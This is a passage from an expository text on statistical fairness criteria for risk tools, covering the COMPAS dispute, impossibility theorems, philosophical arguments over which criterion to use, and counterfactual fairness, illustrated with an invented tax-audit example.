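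The corrected figures slightly weaken the defence of COMPAS. On the published counts, the gap in PPV is about 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 8, so chance could just about explain it. On the corrected figures, the gap is about 6 points, with an interval of about 2 to 10. At this threshold, then, COMPAS does not quite satisfy predictive parity, and the white people it flags are more likely to be flagged wrongly than the Black people it flags.

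### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings are connected by simple arithmetic. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. The number with positive labels is *np*, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. The number with negative labels is *n*(1 − *p*), and the tool flags a share FPR of those. So

TP = *np*(1 − FNR) and FP = *n*(1 − *p*) × FPR.

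Since PPV is TP / (TP + FP), the ratio FP / TP equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting the two expressions into that ratio and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their FPRs can differ only because of the odds that a member of the group has a positive label. These odds rise with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR.

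In the tax example, the PPV is 70% and the FNR is 30% in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.3. Group A's base-rate odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which makes its FPR 7.5%. Group B's are 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, which makes its FPR 20%. No choice of features or learning algorithm can change these FPRs while the PPVs, FNRs and base rates stay the same.

Suppose the office decides that honest people in group B should face the same risk of a needless audit as those in group A. Something else then has to change:

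| | FPR | FNR | PPV | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7.5% | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| Group B, as tested | 20% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Group B, with A's FPR and FNR | 7.5% | 30% | 86% | 32.5% |
| Group B, with A's FPR and PPV | 7.5% | 74% | 70% | 15% |
| Group B, with A's PPV and flag rate | 10% | 65% | 70% | 20% |

In the third row, the tool flags 45 honest returns in group B instead of 120 and still catches 280 errors, so 280 of its 325 flags are correct. Equalised odds now holds, but predictive parity fails by 16 percentage points. In the fourth row, predictive parity holds, but the tool misses nearly three-quarters of group B's errors.

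Each version of group B matches group A on two of the four rates. This is because once a group's size and base rate are known, only two numbers in its table can vary: how many positive cases the tool flags and how many negative cases it flags. Matching two rates normally fixes both numbers, which determine the other rates.

The criteria need not conflict if a tool never flags anyone wrongly. Its FPR is then zero and its PPV is 100% in every group, and its FNRs can be equal too, whatever the base rates. An office might come close to this by flagging only the most blatant cases.

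For COMPAS, Chouldechova concludes that the gaps in error rates are a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates. These two conditions explain why a gap exists but reveal little about its size. According to ProPublica's published counts, COMPAS missed 28% of Black reoffenders. If it had missed the same share of white reoffenders and kept its PPV for white defendants, their FPR would have been 32% instead of 23%, and the FPR gap with Black defendants would have been 13 points instead of 21. This calculation doesn't establish whether anyone could have built such a tool from the available data.

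ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* misinterprets the likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR, which is 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. It infers from these ratios that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own table shows the opposite, since 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and white defendants had lower odds to begin with. Two groups with different base rates and equal PPVs must have different likelihood ratios, so the difference is not additional evidence of bias.

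The unequal error rates still matter to the people affected. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone with a low score gets the minimum sentence and everyone else gets the maximum. If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum and the FPRs are those in ProPublica's table, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not.

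### The same conflict for scores

Some offices give officials a score and never set a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that such scores might have to meet:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with negative labels have the same average score in both groups.
- People with positive labels have the same average score in both groups.

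They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Because calibrated scores match the share of positive labels at every level, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people with negative labels and *y* that of people with positive labels. Then

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

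This equation, like Chouldechova's identity, contains the odds of a positive label. If two groups have different values of *p*, they can have the same *x* and *y* only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that everyone with a positive label scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. In the tax example, if returns with errors score 0.6 on average in both groups, returns without errors must average 0.10 in group A and 0.27 in group B.

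When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving every person the same score, equal to the base rate, meets them but is useless for choosing whom to audit. A better solution may not exist, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that finding out whether one does can be computationally very hard if everyone with the same recorded facts must get the same score.

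The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, including when an experienced auditor estimates the risks by hand. A tax office therefore can't avoid the conflict by giving up software, although the conflict may be harder to see when nobody writes the scores down.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity is popular with people who lack labels because it doesn't require them. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) report in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks organisations that use risk profiles to compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. They prove that this comparison is another form of demographic parity and identify when it is compatible with equal error rates.

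A group's flag rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If groups A and B have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one flag rate from the other leaves

difference in flag rates = (*p*ᵦ − *p*ₐ) × (TPR − FPR).

If a tool has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, the gap in their flag rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. A tool whose TPR equals its FPR flags honest and dishonest taxpayers equally often, so it is no better than choosing taxpayers at random. A useful tool therefore cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds when the base rates differ. The version of the tax tool with an FPR of 7.5% and an FNR of 30% in both groups has a gap in flag rates of 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.075), or 12.5 percentage points.

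Equalizing the flag rates can reverse the inequality. Suppose the tool flags 300 returns in each group and still catches 70% of the errors in each. In group A, it flags 140 errors and 160 honest returns, an FPR of 20%. In group B, it flags 280 errors and only 20 honest returns, an FPR of 3%. Someone who checked only the flag rates would find nothing wrong, although an honest taxpayer in group A was six times as likely to face an audit as one in group B. Conversely, a tool with equal error rates can fail the flag-rate check simply because the base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone who relies on demographic parity also examine the base rates, but this is difficult without labels.

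Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. A calibrated score averages 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so its distribution can't be the same in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola combine these results by comparing three requirements on a score: that it has the same distribution in each group, that it has the same distribution in each group among people with the same label, and that people with the same score are equally likely to have a positive label in each group. When base rates differ, no informative score can meet any two of these requirements unless it predicts perfectly.

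Not every pair of criteria for flags conflicts in this way. The last row of the earlier table satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity, since the tool flags 200 returns in each group and 140 of those flags are correct. Predictive parity covers only flagged returns, and the conflict here appears among the unflagged ones. Of the 800 unflagged returns in each group, 60 contain errors in group A and 260 in group B.

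In their main theorem, Matsui Smola and Smola show that if the groups' data differ at all, one can take any finite list of criteria a tool satisfies and construct another that it fails, even when the base rates are equal. This is less damaging than it sounds because their definition of a criterion is very broad. Even a difference between groups in the average number of children on a tax return would count as a violation, though few people would call that unfair in itself.

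### What the theorems do not show

The theorems rule out certain combinations of exact equalities, but an office can sometimes narrow one gap without widening another. If an earlier version of the tax tool had caught 240 of group B's 400 errors and flagged 150 of its 600 honest returns, its FPR for that group would have been 25%, its FNR 40% and its PPV 62%. In the current version, these rates are 20%, 30% and 70%, all closer to group A's. Developers can often make this kind of improvement by finding better data on a poorly predicted group, and the trade-offs begin only when such improvements run out.

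*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Rodolfa and colleagues, who found models for four real public policy problems that had fair false negative rates (FNRs) without giving up any positive predictive value (PPV).

Better prediction also shrinks the unavoidable gap between the groups' FPRs. If the tax tool's PPV rose from 70% to 90% in both groups, with the FNR still at 30%, the FPR would be 1.9% in group A and 5.2% in group B. The gap would fall from 12.5 percentage points to 3.2, but an honest taxpayer in group B would still be 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

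Errors in the labels also make the base rates in these formulas wrong. In the earlier example where 100 of group B's recorded errors were really honest returns, the group's true base rate is 30%. Equal PPVs and FNRs would then require an FPR in group B 1.7 times that in group A, instead of 2.7 times. An office that accepts a large gap as mathematically inevitable may be overlooking that its own auditors' mistakes caused part of it.

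Base rates can also change because people respond to the rules they face. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues for a setting where people decide whether to comply with the law based partly on how the classifier will treat them. If the evidence about people's behaviour is equally informative in every group, the classifier that produces the most compliance has equal error rates across groups. This is a strong condition. Tax offices, for example, often know far more about employees than about people paid in cash.

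Finally, an organisation can apply different fairness criteria to its scores and its flags. According to the same review of earlier work, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) looked for calibrated scores that lead to flags with equal error rates, and worked out exactly when such scores exist. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who required the scores themselves to be both calibrated and balanced. It is also consistent with Chouldechova, because calibrated scores can still produce flags with unequal PPVs.

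### How close a tool can come

Few organisations need exact equality, and a finite sample could not confirm it. Bell and colleagues therefore asked which combinations of error rates are possible if each gap between groups only has to stay within a tolerance, such as 2, 5 or 10 percentage points.

Bell and colleagues began with FPR, FNR and overall accuracy. If every gap between groups must be within a tolerance *t* and the base rates differ by *d*, their formula implies that the FPR and FNR within a group can be at most 2*t*/*d* apart. For the tax office's 20-point difference in base rates and a tolerance of 5 points, that limit is 50 points. Group A's FPR and FNR are 22.5 points apart, well within the limit. With a 2-point tolerance, the limit is 20 points, which they slightly exceed. Bell and colleagues mention a difference of about 10 points in US high-school graduation rates between white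 students and Black and Brown students. With a base-rate difference of that size, a 5-point tolerance hardly restricts the error rates.

For FPR, FNR and PPV they found no simple formula and used computation instead. The tax example gives an idea of what is needed. Suppose a new version of the tool produces these results:

| | Errors caught | Honest returns flagged | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
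| Group A | 140 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 30% | 78% |
| Group B | 260 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 10% | 35% | 81% |

All three gaps are within 5 points, and overall accuracy has risen only from 82% to 85%. Honest taxpayers in group B are still twice as likely as those in group A to face a needless audit. A tolerance of 2 points is much harder to meet. To meet it and still catch about 70% of errors, the tool can flag no more than about 2% of group A's honest returns and 4% of group B's, and at least 90% of its audits must find an error.

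A combination may be arithmetically possible even though no model trained on the data an office has can achieve it. Bell and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five real data sets and found many models that satisfied all three criteria within a small margin, even when base rates differed moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes similar experiments on 18 real data sets, which suggested that the practical trade-offs are often smaller than the impossibility theorems imply.

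The experiments also showed that small gaps can be easier to achieve when an organisation has few loans or interviews to give out. The tax example suggests one reason. If the office had the capacity to catch only 5% of the errors in each group, with a PPV of 70%, the FPRs would be 0.5% and 1.4%. Every gap would be under 1 point, but only because the tool flagged hardly anyone. Honest people in group B would still be 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as honest people in group A.

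This explains much of the apparent disagreement with Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved an approximate version of their theorem too. They measure tolerance as a proportion, so that 5% and 10% are far apart, whereas Bell and colleagues measure it in percentage points. If a score meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most *f*(ε), or people with positive labels have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε) in each group, where

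*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For ε = 1%, *f* is about 0.105. A score that comes this close to meeting all three conditions must therefore be nearly perfect, unless the base rates are within about 10 points of each other. For ε = 5%, *f* is 0.32, so the theorem no longer rules anything out for the tax office's 20-point difference. Such a score may still be impossible, because the bound is loose.

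## Choosing which criterion to apply

An office that can keep several gaps small still has to decide which one matters most, because its tool will usually pass some tests and fail others. The invented tax tool, for example, passes predictive parity but fails equalised odds. The office can't use arithmetic to settle which result to act on, because that depends on what it owes the people it scores. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this since the COMPAS dispute.

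### The case for equal error rates

If the state is going to burden some innocent people by mistake, their risk should not depend on their race or sex. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a version of this idea by distinguishing what an official should believe from what the official should do. Predictive parity helps an official decide how confident to be in a flag without knowing the person's group. What the official should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil trial on the same evidence, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

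Hellman therefore measures how a tool balances the two kinds of mistake by dividing the FPR by the FNR. On ProPublica's published counts, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. For the tax tool, it is 0.25 in group A and 0.67 in group B. It looks as if someone had decided that a false alarm matters less for a Black defendant than for a white one, and less for a taxpayer in group B than for one in group A.

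Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court would presumably release nearly all of them. The ratio between its two kinds of error would differ from the ratio for well-founded arrests, even if it applied the same standard of proof to both. She treats an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion, but not as unfair in itself. It gives an organisation a reason to spend money on checking its data and to ask whether the tool is compounding an earlier injustice. For example, a parole board may find that people who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often. Even if the statistic is correct, a board that relies on it will keep people in prison longer because someone once mistreated them.

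### Whether a higher false positive rate wrongs anyone

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that unequal FPRs are unfair. In Long's main example, a teacher marks papers that deserve either an A or a B. One class has 20 A papers and 10 B papers, and the other has 10 A papers and 20 B papers. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in the second, 4 of them wrongly. A B is correct 80% of the time in both classes, but the FPR, the share of A papers given a B, is 10% in the first class and 40% in the second.

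Filbert, who got a B in the second class for a paper that deserved an A, complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade there. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in the other class, where the teacher would have applied the same standard to the same paper. Long argues that if an inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain about it, and it is not unfair.

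The argument depends on why the rates differ. The teacher marked down 4 of 10 A papers in Filbert's class and 2 of 20 in the other, so either the A papers in Filbert's class were closer to the borderline or the teacher read them less well. If they were borderline, Long is right about Filbert. If the teacher read them badly, Filbert had good reason to prefer the other class. The tax office has the same uncertainty about group B's honest returns, and the FPR alone won't resolve it. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) also links error rates to preferences between groups, by establishing conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy freeness. Envy freeness roughly means that nobody would rather be treated as a member of another group.

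Long also objects to equalising FPRs as a remedy. Suppose a county gave money to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Because the FPR is higher for Black defendants, equalising it would mean setting a higher risk threshold for them, so the county would refuse money to some Black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk. This seems to me decisive against equal FPRs as a general definition of fairness, though someone could still defend them for cases where being flagged is a burden.

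Long accepts that a high FPR can matter indirectly. If the authorities needlessly detain a large share of a community, each further detention may do more damage than the last, which would justify a higher threshold for that community.

### The case for calibration

If a score is supposed to represent a risk, it should represent the same risk for everyone. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and judges detained everyone with an 8. Then 40% of the Black defendants detained at that score would not have been rearrested, compared with 20% of the white defendants. Long points out that this is equivalent to using accurate scores and openly setting a lower risk threshold for detaining Black defendants.

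COMPAS overstated women's risk of reoffending relative to men's. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treated equal scores equally would have been too harsh on women, so Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

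An organisation can, however, discriminate deliberately and still produce calibrated scores. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, 20%, and the rule is to detain anyone whose risk is above 30%. The official uses arrest records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are detained. A bank can do something similar by scoring applicants on their postcode alone. Testers should therefore check which available facts a tool ignores, as well as whether its scores are calibrated.

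### People, coins and rooms

Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that of eleven criteria in the literature, calibration within groups is the only one that fairness might require. The argument uses coins. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Suppose that each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label states:

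| | Coins | Predicted heads | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 12 of 20 | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Room B | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% | 10 of 20 | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems don't apply. No other method could be expected to predict as well, and nobody's room affected their prediction. Yet the algorithm fails equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity. Hedden concludes that since the algorithm is plainly fair, fairness can't require any of these criteria. This counts against both ProPublica's charge against COMPAS and Northpointe's defence of it, because Northpointe relied on the groups having similar PPVs.

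In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone can check it by tossing the coin many times. The developers of COMPAS couldn't test a defendant that way, so they had to estimate each person's risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues compare an insurer that sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record with one that uses the accidents of people of the same age and sex. They argue that the second insurer fails to treat the driver as an individual, which is wrong unless something justifies it. Better predictions may not be enough to justify it. The harm from mistakes may also have to be proportionate across groups, and equalised odds could be the way to ensure that. They don't claim to know which criterion is right.

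Their reply shows that the coin example does not settle the question for tools like COMPAS, but it gives little positive support to equalised odds. Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which an accurate algorithm scores people for something like loan default and the people are then split at random between two rooms. The algorithm's error rates may differ between the rooms, but it is hard to believe that the people in them are owed equal rates. Race and sex are different because they affect how people's lives go. Hedden accepts this, but suggests that the unfairness may then lie in society or in how officials use a prediction, and that changing the algorithm may not be the best response.

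### Accurate scores and one threshold

The tax tool's unequal FPRs could arise even if its scores were exactly right and the office treated equal scores equally. Suppose it gives only three scores, and the office flags returns with a score above 50%:

| Score | Group A: returns | Group A: with errors | Group B: returns | Group B: with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (flagged) | 200 | 140 | 400 | 280 |
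| 20% | 0 | 0 | 600 | 120 |
| 7.5% | 800 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The office flags 60 of 800 honest returns in group A and 120 of 600 in group B, matching the false positive rates of 7.5% and 20% in its test. The gap comes entirely from how risk is spread within each group.

Error rates can differ between groups even when the same risk threshold applies to everyone, because they also depend on people far from that threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the usual legal and economic ideas of discrimination concern the margin, meaning how risky someone has to be before the decision goes against them.

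The office could lower group B's FPR to 7.5% by flagging only 150 of that group's 400 high-risk returns, while still auditing every return with the same risk in group A. It could instead raise group A's FPR to 20% by auditing about 108 more returns with a risk of 7.5%, about 100 of them honest. Neither option would be easy to defend to the people audited under it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a group's FPR is a poor measure of how well the group is doing. Suppose police start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release all of them before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The FPR for Black defendants falls, because the number of harmless defendants has grown and the number detained has not. Making the predictions worse can also lower the FPR. In the Broward County data, the researchers made the scores of Black defendants less accurate, and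 the groups' FPRs became equal only when those scores were barely better than random.

### What "true risk" depends on

In these arguments, a person's true risk is the share of people with the same recorded facts who have a positive label, so it depends on which facts are recorded. Among the 400 returns in group B with a score of 70%, 120 are honest. With sales records from online marketplaces, the office might find that 90 of these 120 were clearly in order. Group B's FPR would then fall from 20% to 5%, although those 90 taxpayers would be no more honest than when the office scored them at 70%.

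A high FPR for a group does not necessarily mean that an organisation has poor data on that group. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel found a much higher FPR for Black defendants than for white defendants, although their model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. The office would have to examine directly how informative its data are for each group.

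An accurate risk estimate can also reflect past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that discrimination helped produce the differences in reoffending, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying them accurately. Mayson, however, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that it may be impossible to measure some risks without racial distortion, and that the state can't use such risks to justify coercion. Kasy, in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), objects that most definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's aim, such as profit, for granted and count only departures from it as bias. By that standard, a bank that lends only to the people most likely to repay is unbiased, even if its loans make the rich richer. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare.

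These objections weaken the claim that a single threshold is enough for fairness, but they don't justify equal error rates as the criterion, because those rates depend on the same data and labels.

### What the criteria would have cost in Broward County

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what a court would give up by satisfying each criterion. They used ProPublica's records for 3,377 defendants and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The safest way to do that was to detain everyone above a single risk threshold. This rule would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%.

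They compared this rule with the safest rule that met each criterion:

| Criterion | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal FPRs | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe one county's defendants from 2013 and 2014 and share the weaknesses of ProPublica's analysis, which used rearrest as the label and selected cases in a way that overstated the reoffending rate. The calculation also treats detention as equally harmful for every defendant and leaves out alternatives such as supervision.

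With the number of detainees fixed, meeting one of these criteria meant releasing some people with a higher predicted risk and detaining others with a lower one. This holds regardless of the exact figures. An organisation that adopts a criterion should estimate the harm this trade-off would cause in its own decisions, both to the people flagged and to everyone else.

### The case for demographic parity

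The arguments so far depend on the labels being accurate. If managers have underrated women for years, an employer can't use those ratings to find out how many capable women its tool rejects, but it can still compare the selection rates for men and women. There is also a case for demographic parity when the labels are accurate but reflect unjust differences in opportunity. A university may find that students from bad schools get lower marks in their first year and still think it should admit more applicants from those schools.

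The usual objection to demographic parity is that it ignores real differences in need or risk. Hedden notes that even a perfectly accurate algorithm would violate it whenever base rates differed between groups. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so a clinic that recalled equal shares of each for further tests would either alarm many healthy men or miss most of the women who were ill. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that such tests often flag hiring practices that don't need scrutiny and miss ones that do.

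Demographic parity is most useful when an organisation distrusts its labels or has decided to distribute a benefit more evenly. In the second case, the organisation should state that aim openly, because it is making a policy choice rather than correcting an error in the classifier.

### A procedure for choosing

Hellman and Hedden disagree about much, but both think that a failed criterion can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in itself. An organisation can therefore measure a gap, and investigate it, without committing itself to making the gap zero. That makes the choice of a primary metric easier, because the metric only has to pick out the problem most worth investigating. The following steps should be enough for most tools:

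1. Write down whom each kind of mistake harms, and how badly. If false positives do most of the harm, start with the FPR. If false negatives do, start with the FNR.
2. Ask whether the labels are trustworthy for every group. If they aren't, recheck a sample before relying on any error rate, or use selection rates in the meantime.
3. Ask whether a flag brings help or punishment. When it brings help, the people whom the tool misses have the stronger complaint, and a group with greater need should get more flags.
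4. Consult people from the groups concerned, describing each possible gap in plain words and explaining what might cause it.
5. Fix the primary metric, the groups and the largest acceptable gap in a dated document before anyone sees the results. Report the other metrics too, but don't let them replace the primary one afterwards.

An organisation can sometimes change its answer to the third question. Mayson argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint wherever possible. A tax office could likewise send some people a letter offering help with their return instead of auditing them, which would make a false positive much less serious.

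Little evidence exists on how best to consult people. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 participants to judge an imaginary medical system. Their judgements depended partly on what they believed had caused the differences between groups, and they did not equate fairness with simple statistical parity. The study was small and no participant's own treatment was at stake, but it suggests that asking people to pick a metric from a list of definitions would reveal little.

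Without the fifth step, the tax office could announce that its tool passes predictive parity and equal opportunity, and never mention the honest taxpayers in group B.

### An audit screen, a cancer screen and a hiring screen

In the audit screen, a false positive takes up an honest taxpayer's time, causes worry and may mean paying an adviser, while a false negative loses the public some revenue. Because a flag is a burden, the FPR is the best primary metric here. The office has reason to doubt its auditors' labels, so it should measure the FPR on returns that experienced auditors have rechecked. It should also check calibration to help tell whether a gap comes from the spread of risk or from scores that overstate the risk in one group. The invented tool would fail, with a gap of 12.5 percentage points, and the office would have to find out why.

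In a cancer screen, a flag leads to further tests and possibly to treatment, so the worst mistake is to miss someone who is ill, and the FNR should be the primary metric. Predictive parity would be a dangerous substitute because a test can satisfy it while missing far more sick people in one group than in another. In one of Hellman's invented examples, a positive result on a disease test is right about 75% of the time in each of two groups, but the test finds 91% of the sick people in one group and only 42% in the other. To count the cancers it missed, the clinic needs follow-up records, which will be less complete for people who rarely see a doctor. The clinic should still watch the FPR, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

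The choice is harder for the hiring screen. Flagged applicants get interviews, so the employer should in principle compare false negative rates, but it has performance records only for people it hired, and these are usually managers' ratings. Until it has better data, such as graded work samples from randomly selected applicants, its primary metric should be the selection rate for each job, as far as the law allows. If the rates differ widely between groups, the employer should examine what the tool measures and whether the job requires it. Even if the rates are similar, the tool may be picking the wrong people from one or both groups.

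## Testing for counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires each taxpayer's result to be the same as if she had belonged to the other group, with everything that the difference in group causes also changed. The criteria applied so far don't show whether the office would have left an honest taxpayer in group B alone if she had belonged to group A. Nobody can observe what would have happened to her, so a tester has to calculate it from a model of what causes what.

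### The definition and the causal model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the criterion using a causal model with three parts. The observable variables are the recorded facts about a person, with the person's group written *A* and everything else written *X*. (Here *A* can stand for any group, not only group A in the tax example.) The background variables, *U*, are unrecorded factors that none of the observable variables cause, such as an appetite for risk. The structural equations give the value of each observable variable from the values of its causes. Researchers usually draw the model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

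Write *Ŷ*(*a*) for the tool's output when someone sets the group to *a* and recomputes everything the group affects. The tool is counterfactually fair if, for every person with facts *x* and group *a*, every possible output *y* and every other group *a′*,

P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).

Both sides describe the same person, with the facts as they really are to the right of the bar. Only the group that the tester sets is different. The calculation has three steps:

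1. Infer the person's background factors from the facts on file.
2. Set the group to the other value and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recompute every variable that the group affects, then run the tool on the result.

The definition uses probabilities because the first step often leaves the values of the background factors uncertain. When it does, the tester repeats the other two steps for many plausible values.

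### One taxpayer, worked through

Suppose the tax tool looks only at *X*, the number of cash income sources on a return. Its score is 10*X*, and it flags scores of 50 or more. Let *A* be 0 for people in group A and 1 for people in group B, and suppose that

*X* = *U* + 2*A*,

so that belonging to group B gives a person two more cash sources than she would otherwise have had.

A taxpayer in group B has six cash sources. She scores 60, and the tool flags her. Her background value is *U* = 6 − 2 = 4. With her group set to 0, she has 4 + 0 = 4 cash sources and scores 40, so the tool does not flag her. Because her result depends on her group, the tool fails the test for counterfactual fairness.

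An attribute-swap test, which changes only the group marker, would show no difference. If the tester changed "B" to "A" on her return and left the six cash sources in place, the formula would give 60 again because it never uses the group.

The people affected are those near the threshold, which in group B means those with five or six cash sources. Someone with seven would still have five in group A and would still score 50. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) summarises such results with switch rates. If 150 of the 400 people the tool flags in group B had five or six cash sources, the switch rate among those flagged would be 37.5%.

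The office could pass the test by scoring people on 10(*X* − 2*A*), which equals 10*U*. This is the same as keeping the threshold at 50 for group A and raising it to 70 for group B. The tool has to know each person's group to do this, so deleting that variable would make the repair impossible. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers and members of one race both tend to prefer red cars, but race has no effect on accidents. A linear price formula that uses only the car's colour overcharges that race, while one fitted to both colour and race does not.

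### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on survey data for 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year grade from earlier college grades and the score on the law-school entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex affected all three.

They built two fair models. The first assumes that an unrecorded quantity, "knowledge", influences all three results and does not depend on race or sex. It makes predictions from an estimate of each student's knowledge. The second uses how far each student's college grades and exam score lie above or below the values predicted from race and sex alone, much like *X* − 2*A* in the tax example.

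| Model | What it uses | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, exam score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair, knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, residuals | Distance from the race-and-sex prediction | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors are 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. That overstates how much accuracy the school would lose, because the errors are measured against first-year grades, which the researchers believe are biased too.

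To test the two ordinary models, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true and used it to generate students' results with their real race and with a different one. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed, although the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference because sex barely affected college grades or exam scores in the fitted model. These findings hold only if the knowledge model is right, and Kusner and colleagues left validating such models to other methods.

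### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

Group membership can affect a decision without making it unfair. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley rejected a larger share of women than of men, and women tended to apply for courses with higher rejection rates. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if course choice is up to the applicant, a university can accept a gap that arises from that choice and still forbid any other effect of gender on admission. To test for this path-specific fairness, the tester marks each route from the group to the decision as allowed or forbidden, and changes the group only along the forbidden routes.

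*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which race affects educational opportunities, which affect both an applicant's preparation and their admissions test score. A college might accept the effect of race through preparation but not the effect of paid coaching on test scores. The tester would then recompute the test score using the applicant's actual preparation and the opportunities the applicant would have had as a member of another race.

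In the tax example, suppose members of group B have one extra cash source because employers keep them out of salaried jobs, and another because many of them choose to trade at markets. If the office forbids only the first route, the taxpayer with six cash sources has five in the comparison. She scores 50 and the tool still flags her, so there is no violation in her case. A taxpayer with five cash sources would drop to four and escape the flag, so the tool still fails the test in his case. The office has to decide which routes are acceptable, because this can't be determined from the tax records.

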